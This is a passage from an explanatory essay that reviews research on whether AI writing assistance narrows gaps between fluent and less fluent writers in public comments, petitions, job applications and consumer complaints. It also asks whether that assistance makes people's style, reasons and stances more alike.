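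*Bridging or broadening Gaps?* studied 327 native and non-native writers of English in the United States, who each drafted a cover letter for an imaginary job. They then received an AI version in either simple or advanced vocabulary and could use as much of it as they liked. Non-native writers took more from the simple version and native writers more from the advanced one, especially when they had little confidence in their writing. Whether people thought the AI text was better than their own did not explain this pattern.

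The experiment measured how much AI text people used but not the quality of their letters, so we can't tell from it whether the quality gap narrowed. It does show that the same help may affect people differently. If an assistant writes like the lawyer, the lawyer may accept its suggestions while the vendor may leave them out. The vendor might be right to leave them out, because it is hard to check whether a sentence expresses what you mean if you would never have used its words.

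Narrowing the gap in writing may not narrow the gap in results. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) found that help with résumés improved spelling more for non-native English speakers than for native speakers. It did not find a larger increase in hiring for non-native speakers, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

### Does the gain outlast the tool?

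A participant who can use an assistant for every consultation may not need to learn anything from it. But she needs some skill of her own if she has to speak at a hearing, answer an official's question or check the assistant's draft.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn from practising with AI in *Coach not crutch*. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more" and "Make reading easy". One group then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them. Another group practised alone, and a third did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

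People who practised with AI made about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice as those who practised alone. Even so, their unaided letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher, and 0.41 higher in another test the next day. In a further experiment, people who only looked at an AI-revised letter improved as much as those who used the tool, so the improvement seems to have come from seeing the example rather than from editing with AI.

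GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool had demonstrated, so higher scores may not show that the letters were better in general. To test this, the researchers showed people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI had a modest advantage, winning 54% of these comparisons against 50% for those who had practised alone. In another experiment, practice with AI led to higher scores than feedback from professional editors, but people choosing whom to interview favoured the two groups' letters equally.

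The benefit did not differ significantly by education or initial writing skill, so weaker writers improved but stayed about as far behind stronger ones. More than three quarters of the participants in the main experiment had college degrees, and the longest delay was one day, so we don't know whether someone like the vendor would learn as much or still remember it at the next consultation.

Cruces and colleagues also tested participants without AI. Right after the main task, participants had to explain the cause of the problem to their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated participants who had access to the assistant during the main task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. More educated participants gained 0.071, which could be due to chance. The education gap was 0.300 without earlier access and 0.200 with it, but this difference could also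 be due to chance. So AI didn't measurably harm participants' understanding, but most of its equalizing effect disappeared once the tool was removed.

A later version of the paper by Cruces and colleagues divides the users by how much help they got and how much effort they made. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies however much effort they made, but they did substantially better on the unaided questions only if they had also worked hard on the task. The researchers did not assign effort at random, so perhaps hard-working people would have understood the problem better anyway.

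Dhillon and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion from their finding that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions to writing alone. They suggest that people had come to rely on the AI. Their design can't show this. In two of the three task orders, the task without help came directly after paragraph suggestions, and in the third, paragraph suggestions came last. The drop could simply mean that people write worse without help than with it. Detecting dependence would require comparing unaided texts by people who had just used the assistant with unaided texts by people who hadn't.

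### What the graders were looking for

In most of these experiments, the model had everything it needed to write a good text. Cruces and colleagues loaded the business report into the assistant before participants began. They gave up to six of the ten content points for a correct diagnosis and the other four for a workable solution. A less educated participant could therefore catch up by having the model find the answer. The vendor's assistant would have no report on her morning takings, so unless she mentioned them, it could write a clear, well-organised comment that left them out.

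Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for fairly generic writing and no knowledge of a particular workplace. When they contacted participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job. Most of them said it lacked knowledge specific to their work, such as their customers or their company's products.

Job applications are more like a consultation, because part of a good letter is specific to the applicant. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) describes research at Tilburg University in which recruiters from companies such as Philips and Rabobank judged letters written with and without ChatGPT. The letters written with it scored higher on average, but the improvement was mainly in the standard parts. The applicants' explanations of why they wanted the job, which often matter most to recruiters,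 hardly changed, and neither did their chances of getting it.

The argumentative texts in the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues are perhaps the most similar to public comments, since people had to take a position. Raters judged how well each text answered the question, how concise it was and how well it argued, so a text could have done well on all three while arguing the opposite of what its author believed.

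Who gains most may also depend on how open-ended the task is. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Cruces and colleagues mention a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more from AI. Other experiments have found either similar gains at every level of education or smaller time savings for Indian writers than for Americans.

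A model can turn almost any position into a tidy three-paragraph consultation comment, but the participant still has to decide what the council ought to know, and there is no answer key for that. If the vendor and the lawyer both used an assistant, a grader might give both comments an 85. The vendor's comment could cover the 100-metre rule and her lost income but leave out the customers who have only ten minutes between bus and train. The grader wouldn't take off points for the omission, because only the vendor knows about it.

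## Do AI-assisted public comments and petitions get a better hearing?

An official who reads consultation responses decides which points to answer, pass on or act on. Even a large improvement in a comment's writing may not change any of these decisions.

Arsenault and Kreps asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some alone. At every level of education, people found writing easier with the model, but they didn't report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the comments written with the model, whatever the writer's education.

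The model raised the ratings but didn't narrow the gap between educational groups, because no group gained disproportionately. Less educated people caught up in the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, but in that experiment the assistant already had the facts.

### An equal gain and a cut-off

Arsenault and Kreps argue that an equal gain may still matter more to less educated people, because it could lift their comments over the threshold at which policymakers take them seriously. People whose comments already pass it need the gain less.

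Suppose five less educated people's comments would score 25, 42, 44, 46 and 63 out of 100 without help, and five more educated people's comments would score 44, 56, 64, 72 and 84. The averages are 44 and 64. If an AI assistant adds 10 points to every comment, the gap between the averages stays at 20. How many people in each group get serious attention depends on how officials choose which comments to focus on.

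| Officials take seriously | Less educated, without → with help | More educated, without → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment that scores at least 50 | 1 → 4 | 4 → 5 |
| Every comment that scores at least 75 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| The best five comments | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 |

With a cut-off of 50, the argument works well, but only because three people in the less educated group were just below it. With a cut-off of 75, the same 10 points help one person in the more educated group and nobody in the less educated group. If officials have time for only five comments, they read the same five as before, because everyone's score has risen by the same amount.

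Real consultations probably mix both kinds of rule. US agencies must answer every significant comment, however many arrive, which resembles a fixed cut-off. But a comment's significance depends on the points it raises, so better prose alone may not help it qualify. A six-sentence summary, by contrast, has room for a limited number of points. Officials who get used to tidy comments may also start to expect more, and if the cut-off rose from 50 to 60, the benefit in the first row would disappear.

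Arsenault and Kreps offer the threshold as a possibility, but their experiment couldn't test it because no policymaker had to act on a mock comment.

### A writing tool for petitions

In 2023, Change.org, a website where people write petitions for others to sign, introduced a tool that uses an OpenAI model to turn a short description of a cause into a full draft. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines what the tool changed, using 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024.

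They could do this because Change.org launched the tool at different times in different countries. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from October 2023, but internal logistics delayed it in Australia until late December. Australia could therefore serve as a control group for eleven weeks. The researchers left out the six months before October, when Change.org was trying out versions of the tool on some users.

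A simple comparison of petitions before and after the launch would mix up the tool's effect with everything else that changed in 2023, including the spread of ChatGPT. Comparing Australian and American petitions during the eleven weeks would mix it up with lasting differences between the countries. The difference-in-differences method deals with both problems by comparing changes:

effect of access = change in countries with the tool − change in Australia

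Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of petitions that reach ten signatures falls from 40% to 37% in the countries with the tool and from 36% to 35% in Australia. The first group lost 3 points but would presumably have lost 1 anyway, so the estimated effect is −2 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Corpus and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends for 65 weeks before the trials began, which makes the assumption plausible but can't prove it.

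| | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |

The tool made the petitions 49% longer and raised their reading level by one and a half school grades. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in the titles, where "stop" and "let" had been popular before. The petitions also became more alike, although some of this increase in similarity may come from their greater length, which the calculation does not adjust for.

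Fourteen graduate students rated a sample of 417 petitions on a scale from 1 to 5 and scored the newer ones higher. The average for writing quality was 2.73 before the tool was introduced and 3.43 after, and persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. This comparison has no Australian control group, so other AI tools may explain some of the increase.

Yet the petitions didn't attract more support. The estimated drop in comments could be due to chance. For the drop in signatures, chance is an unlikely explanation if months are treated as the independent units (p = 0.001), but a plausible one if countries are (p = 0.07), though four countries are too few for that second calculation to be reliable. So it's doubtful that the tool did any harm. A large benefit is also unlikely, since even the 95% confidence intervals calculated by country extend only to gains of about 1 point for signatures and 3.3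 points for comments.

### Access is not the same as use

Corpus and colleagues knew when each country got the tool but not who used it. People who choose to use AI may be busier, or worse at writing, than people who don't, so comparing users with non-users would confuse these differences with the effect of AI. Comparing people by country and date avoids this problem, because whether someone lived in Australia in November 2023 had nothing to do with how well they wrote.

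The disadvantage is that the effect on users gets diluted. The researchers trained a program to recognise the tool's drafts, and in the last of the eleven weeks it classified 68% of petitions in the three countries as AI-generated, compared with 28% in Australia. Australia's figure was above zero partly because of false alarms and partly because Australians could use other AI tools. The experiment therefore compared higher AI use with lower AI use. If AI help made a petition 10 points more likely to reach ten signatures, a 40-point difference in use would raise the share of petitions reaching ten by only 4 points. Dilution can hide a small benefit, but it can't make a benefit look like a loss.

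If petitions compete for the same signatures, people who use the tool may gain at the expense of those who don't, while the average stays flat. Corpus and colleagues point out that they measured the effect on the platform, not on individual users. They also think that most readers find petitions through friends, social media or the news rather than by browsing the site. If so, petitions may not compete much.

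The number of people writing petitions didn't rise, which counts against another possible explanation, that the tool drew in weaker writers who pulled the average down. The researchers also looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, 30% of first petitions and 25% of second ones received a comment. Corpus and colleagues see this as further evidence that access to the tool is associated with worse outcomes. The evidence is weak, partly because of regression to the mean and partly because the extra decline for people who gained access is smaller than its standard error in the researchers' model.

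The group most relevant to less fluent participants is the 3,147 people whose first petition received no comments. Those who had the tool for their second petition did no better than those who didn't. This isn't quite a test of weak writers, since a well-written petition can also get no comments if its author has few friends online or the cause interests nobody else.

### Why better petitions won no more support

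Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations but could not test any of them directly. One is that the tool improved the wording but not the substance. Titles did become slightly less concrete. For example, "Let the food carts stay at the station" might become "Implement fair policies for street vendors", which sounds more official but tells a commuter less.

Another possible explanation is that people care less about a petition that took them two minutes to write, so they don't share it. That would reduce signatures on Change.org, but it matters less in a consultation, where the vendor doesn't have to recruit supporters. Finally, readers may have suspected AI use and trusted the petitions less. Change.org didn't tell readers about the tool at the time, though they may have recognized AI writing from the style.

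Persuasiveness also became less strongly linked to receiving comments after the tool's launch, a problem that improving the tool may not solve. Each extra point for persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of receiving a comment by 2.4 before the launch, but by only 1.2 afterwards. The link between writing quality and success also seemed to disappear, but in a sample of 417 petitions that change could be due to chance.

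### When everyone writes well

Busy readers often treat good writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This works as long as well-informed people are more likely than others to write well. Suppose that half of all commenters are well informed, and that 80% of them write well, compared with 20% of the rest. A reader can then be 80% confident that the author of a well-written comment is well informed, but only 20% confident if the comment is badly written.

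If everyone uses AI and writes well, good prose no longer separates the two groups, and the reader goes back to rating every comment's credibility at 50%. The lawyer's apparent credibility falls from 80% to 50%. The vendor, who is well informed but writes badly, rises from 20% to 50%, provided that the reader doesn't replace fluency with a clue that is even less favourable to her. She would have risen to 80% if she had been one of the few people with AI.

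Scientific papers offer some evidence that prose is becoming a less useful clue to quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before or without formal publication, from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers used a program to estimate from each abstract whether a paper was written with AI, and measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

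These are correlations, and complex writing isn't the same as good writing. The program also probably missed people who had edited the AI's text heavily, so the assisted group may contain unusually many authors who put little work into their papers. But a reviewer can't easily tell those authors from the others, so impressive prose becomes a poorer guide to a paper's quality. The study doesn't show that reviewers have stopped relying on impressive prose.

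If they do, Kusumegi and colleagues fear that they will look at the authors' reputations and universities instead. That would work against one of the benefits the team found. After adopting AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

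Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs, have already made a similar switch. In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that afterwards the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%, which favours people with a long record over newcomers, even newcomers who write well.

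The tool may still have helped the people who had it. Cui and colleagues estimate that access made a reply 5.2% more likely, but the estimate didn't hold up in all their checks. They also found that workers got more offers when they spent longer editing the AI's draft, but editing made no difference to grades in Noy and Zhang's more generic tasks.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same website to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI and the least able fifth 14% more often. As with the lawyer and the vendor, people whom the old clue had favoured lost and others gained. But the least able workers gained because employers could no longer tell them from able ones, whereas the vendor knew more about the morning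 trade than anyone else and had been unable to show it.

Officials have no reputation scores for members of the public, so they might look instead at a commenter's job or organisation, which would again favour the lawyer. They might also become wary of polished comments. Planning Magazine reports that many people believe AI influenced a 7–5 vote by Southern California's air-quality board against a rule to phase out gas appliances. If officials come to associate fluent comments with organised campaigns, someone who used AI only to explain her own view could lose credibility.

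### Complaints with better results

Writing with AI seems to have helped Americans who complained about banks and other financial firms. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints made to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that using a language model raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

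Unlike the petition study, this study estimates the effect of using AI. People who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have made it look less helpful than it was. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether people use AI but should have no other influence on their results. If it does influence results in another way, the estimate could be wrong.

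Better style is probably only part of the reason. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), which covers nearly two million complaints to the same agency, finds that people with higher incomes and more education are more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and that firms respond more to such complaints. A language model could easily suggest asking for a refund to someone who had only described what went wrong.

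In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested the effect of style by having models rewrite complaints in 36 ways that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a model called Jev, then decided what the firm should do. Styles associated with more education and higher status did slightly better, but the rate at which complaints won money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. All three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. These ratios are so large partly because the factual changes were drastic, with one version adding a documented bank error and a financial loss.

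Individual decisions varied more than the group averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the social group whose style they imitated. A rewrite could therefore change one person's result without reliably helping less fluent people as a group.

Priest studied decisions by models, while Shin and colleagues studied responses by firms, so their figures aren't directly comparable. If firms also care much more about facts than style, most of the 6.9 points must come from what AI led people to include. Complaints are well suited to AI help because the firm has to decide about one customer, who usually knows what happened and what she wants back. But the council has to decide about every cart at the station. If an assistant asks the vendor only what outcome she wants, it will learn that she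 opposes the ban, which the council could have learned from a tick box.

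## Do texts by different people become more alike when they use AI help?

If a hundred street vendors told an assistant only that they opposed the ban, the council would receive a hundred similar, well-written comments. The comments might share a style, such as long sentences and the word "furthermore". They might give the same reasons, such as lost income. Or they might take the same stance, because the assistant had made both furious and lukewarm opponents sound moderate.

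A shared style does the council little harm. It may even be fairer, since an official can't hold the vendor's English against her if it reads like the lawyer's. The council loses more if people's reasons become alike, because it asked for comments to learn things it didn't know. If stances converge, the council will misjudge how many people object and how strongly. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) divides the subject in a similar way, into language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence is much better for style than for reasons or stance.

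### A narrower range of styles

The largest study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), analysed the style of more than 880,000 texts. It reports that AI rewriting cut the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but that range comes from a much smaller experiment within the study. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release, and compared how widely the texts' complexity scores varied before and after. The percentages below are calculated from the variances they published for two of their prompts.

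| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% (may be chance) | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% (may be chance) | −51% | −24% |

Even correcting grammar usually narrowed the range of styles. The exception was Llama 3, whose corrections made the abstracts more varied.

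Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a percentage cut in variance overstates how much closer the texts have moved. If every text keeps a share *m* of its distance from the model's default, the variance falls to *m*² times its old value. Texts therefore keep about 89% of their distance when variance falls by 21%, and about 71% when it falls by 50%, so on this measure most of each writer's individual style remained.

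But the remaining variation may not come from the writers. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays, and GPT-5 scored each essay from 1 to 5 on how well its parts connected. When the prompt simply asked for an improved essay, the variance of these scores fell by 78%, which would put *m* at about 0.47. However, the average score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third, so the gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05, about 4% of its original size. The rewritten essays still differed somewhat, but their scores depended very little on how cohesive the students' own versions had been.

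Few students would object to a more cohesive essay, but the changes in scores for original organisation are less welcome, because the model's default was in the middle of the range. The 505 most conventional essays gained 0.72 points on average, while the 34 most original lost 0.81. Luck in the first scoring may explain part of that loss, since the researchers picked out so few essays at the extreme.

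Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a program trained on people's own texts could still infer things about the writers from AI rewrites. Its score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.49. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. Some of the decline may have occurred because the program wasn't trained on rewritten texts, and one that was might find clues that this one missed.

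Losing these clues can help or harm a participant. The vendor may be glad if nobody can guess her background from her sentences. But the program's errors were skewed toward guessing that people whose texts had been rewritten were older, male or Democrats, so a council that used such a program to check which groups had responded could get a false picture.

Outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues examined about 778,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts from several years. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of the writing varied less in all three. For stories and abstracts, but not for news, the share of AI-written texts also helped predict later falls in variance. These findings are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment because the abstracts had been growing more uniform for years before ChatGPT, and the test on stories used 20 months of past values to predict each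 month in a series of only 83 months.

In the rewriting experiment, the originals and their rewrites were very close in meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models kept the core content and changed the style. However, the models had a complete text to work from, and a participant who struggles to write may not be able to provide one.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

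Suggestions that appear while someone is still deciding what to write can change the content as well as the style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Participants wrote one text each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

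The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions. The texts were about equally long in all groups, so length can't explain the increase. With AI, Indians' texts were 0.22 standard deviations closer to those Americans wrote alone, while Americans' texts were only 0.12 closer to those Indians wrote alone. Both effects are small, and they are less certain than the published tests indicate, because those tests treat thousands of pairs as independent observations although only 118 people wrote the texts.

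This similarity score reflects both style and content. The emails are the best evidence on style, since they gave people little reason to mention anything specific to their country. A program that guessed the writer's country from the email was right 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had AI suggestions. Always guessing India would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

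The effect on content is less clear. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. None of the 24 Indians writing alone chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. The share choosing Christmas barely changed, from three of 24 to five of 36. Most people ignored the first suggestion and wrote about their actual favorites.

They may still have written about it in less detail. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, with AI, described the same festival as a time of family gatherings, gifts and happiness. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the difference and did not count how often it occurred. If it is common, it would matter a great deal in a consultation, because the vendor's "nobody comes" could become a sentence about the importance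 of small businesses, even if her topic and position stayed the same.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the suggestions helped Americans more, but both groups saved similar amounts of time. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans benefited more only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, because Indians accepted more suggestions to achieve a similar gain. This ratio tends to fall as people accept more suggestions, although the researchers tried to limit this effect by excluding texts with more than seven accepted suggestions.

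### The same few reasons

Most experiments on similarity in content come from research on creativity. In the best-known one, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who received ideas from a model wrote stories that were better and more similar to one another, according to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 such studies. It looked at the range of meanings in people's work, which is closer to reasons than to style or stance. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work done with AI was more alike by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow two equally wide bell curves, a randomly chosen assisted text would be more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time,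 compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport. Of the tasks in the analysis, this kind most resembles a consultation, but people who suggest ideas for buses in an experiment may have no stake in the outcome. The vendor already has something to say, so she may depend less on the model's ideas.

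For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers from 195 *New York Times* debates on public questions, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Models from five companies then answered the same questions. The models wrote their essays from scratch, so the study examines generated text, not text that people wrote with AI help.

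The researchers counted an argument as unique if no other argument in a small sample from the same debate largely matched it. Samples of equal size are necessary because a larger group will contain more matches by chance. For argument *i*, the chance of being unique is

C(*n* − 1 − *d*ᵢ, *k* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d*ᵢ is how many of the others match argument *i*, *k* is the size of the sample, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In the cleanliness debate, two of the nine human writers argued for basic hygiene without an anxious pursuit of sterility. In a sample of five, each of their arguments has a chance of 35/70, or one half, of being unique. All five models made the same argument, so for each of them the chance is zero. The other writers discussed advertising, religious purification and the messiness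 of suburban life, among other things.

On average across the debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. A council would probably see a smaller gap. Newspaper editors tend to invite people who will disagree in interesting ways, whereas many vendors would make the same point about income even without AI help. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removed any variety among those essays.

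Their other comparison is more useful here because it resembles drafting from notes. They gave the models a human writer's main argument, a short anonymous biography and a description of the tone, and the models had to supply the supporting reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 18.4% when the same model wrote for different people. That was more than the 9.1% for essays written without such notes, but the notes still did not lead the models to the reasons those writers would have used. Humans more often cited a particular case or measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while the models more often gave general principles. Petitions on Change.org also became more alike after the site introduced its drafting tool, though their greater length may explain part of the increase.

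A small average increase in similarity can accompany a serious loss, because rare reasons are the easiest to lose altogether. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants would mention lost income and only one would mention the ten minutes between bus and train. If AI help gives each mention a 30% chance of being dropped, about 140 people still mention income, and the council learns as much about it as before. But there is a 30% chance that the council never learns about the ten minutes, and that loss would barely change the average similarity of the comments.

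*Argument Collapse* provides some evidence that models miss rare arguments. When the researchers asked five models for essays that were as varied as possible, the essays together covered 98.1% of the main arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Automatic evaluators, including models that score texts by predicted human preference, also tended to favour essays with common arguments. Among the human essays, they favoured the common arguments in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator. An unusual reason could therefore be lost when AI helps to write a comment. If it stayed in, it could still rank lower if the council's software had the same preference when sorting responses. However, the evaluators judged essays and did not summarise consultations.

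When GPT-5-mini rewrote the student essays, their scores for the number and integration of viewpoints became more spread out under all three prompts. This seems to offer some support for the idea that an assistant could make people's reasons more varied. But GPT-5-mini couldn't ask the students for their views, so any viewpoint it added came from the model. The score also doesn't record which viewpoints an essay contains. If half of the essays stayed one-sided and the other half gained the same counterargument, the scores would spread out while the essays' reasons became more alike.

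### Do stances converge too?

The evidence on stance is the most limited. In the 97 debates from *Argument Collapse* that had two clear sides, 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposition and 43.1% opposed it. Of the essays that models wrote from the question alone, 56.1% supported it and 34.5% opposed it. Counting only essays that took a side, support was 62% among the models' essays and 54% among the human ones. The models' essays were also milder, with 63.4% taking a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. Asking the models for varied essays lowered the share in favour to the human level, but the positions remained milder.

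When a participant tells the assistant which side she is on, the model doesn't choose her position. Her stance may even come out stronger, since readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues saw assisted writers as slightly more extreme. Perhaps models write cautiously when they have to pick a position and firmly when given one. If so, convergence would mainly be a risk for people who ask the model what to think, while others would appear more certain than they are.

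In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of the participants they surveyed said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. To see how this might affect survey data, they compared answers that people wrote in three studies before ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups. Like *Argument Collapse*, the paper compares people with models and does not include answers that people wrote with AI help.

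In Zulkey (2024), *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Xu distinguishes between people who use a model to express a view they already hold and people who borrow its description of what others think. The second use worries her more because the answer then reflects a common tendency rather than the person's own view. She adds that a company could wrongly conclude from such answers that its employees experience no discrimination. A council that asked vendors how its inspectors treat them could make the same mistake after reading a few hundred polite, balanced replies.

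The survey participants who reported using AI were more often male, Black, Republican or college-educated than those who didn't. If AI softens answers, two groups with the same opinions could seem to disagree because more people in one group used it.

### Differences that nobody wrote down

All these comparisons use people's own writing as the baseline, and there is a good argument that this makes writing help look worse than it is. Less fluent participants may write short, generic comments because they can't manage more. For example, three vendors might each write, "Please no ban, we need the money." One sells breakfast to commuters, one sells soup to hospital staff coming off the night shift, and the third shares her pitch with a brother who can't stand for long. Their almost identical comments leave out these differences. If an assistant asked each of them who their customers were and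 what would happen if they moved, the council might learn something different from each new comment, even if the comments sounded alike.

These three comments are already so alike that a pull towards the model's default can hardly make them more so. But AI help will bring out the vendors' real differences only if it gets new information from each of them. If the model adds its own ideas instead, all three comments will probably get a paragraph on the local economy.

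The survey by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for the argument. According to Zulkey, the most common reason people gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. It's less clear that people who write in a second language produce more uniform texts without AI. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, texts written without AI were slightly more alike among Indians than among Americans, but 85% of the Indians had a university degree and nearly all said they spoke English.

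In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) report the opposite result from the closest thing to a direct test. In March 2026, they asked 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers to complete the sentences "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. One group wrote alone, a second first saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and a third invented the comparison themselves before seeing five suggested explanations for it. The researchers scored each comparison by how close it was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher score means less variety.

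| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the comparison and the explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Non-native speakers working without AI help wrote the most varied comparisons, so the worry about generic answers was unfounded for this task. When the AI suggested comparisons, the answers became more alike in both groups, with no clear difference between the groups. When people had to come up with the comparison themselves, nearly all the variety remained.

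When Dong and Yakura measured the comparison and the explanation together, texts from the group with suggested explanations were clearly more alike than texts from the group without AI. They interpret this as a more uniform style around ideas that remained diverse. But GPT-4o had suggested the words after "because", which in a consultation would be the person's reasons. The experiment can't show whether the explanations became similar in wording, content or both. If the AI's explanations were longer, that could also have raised the similarity score.

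Non-native speakers with AI could also work in their own language, and 37% did. The program then translated their answers into English. Among the people who had AI, this group produced the most varied comparisons, scoring 0.421 (lower means more varied), compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. The difference between the two non-native groups is tiny, and people chose the language themselves, so it is only weak evidence that writing in one's own language helps people express ideas they would otherwise leave out.

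The same experiment suggests why people might prefer the kind of help that makes their writing more alike. Raters who didn't know about the AI judged non-native speakers' comparisons to be more apt and better explained when the writers had seen complete suggestions. Non-native speakers who got help only with the explanation showed no measurable gain on average.

None of these experiments tested whether help brings out differences in less fluent people's views on a policy that would otherwise go unwritten. Dong and Yakura come closest, but their participants wrote metaphors, and the AI never asked them a question. Showing that assisted comments are more varied wouldn't be enough, since a model could invent a different story for each vendor. Researchers would need to interview each person in her own language before she wrote anything. Then they could check whether the people whose reasons differed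 most in the interviews also differed most in their comments, first without help and then with it. If help brings out real differences, the match between interviews and comments should improve, even if all the comments end up in the same polished style.

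## Does the assisted text keep the writer's meaning and stance?

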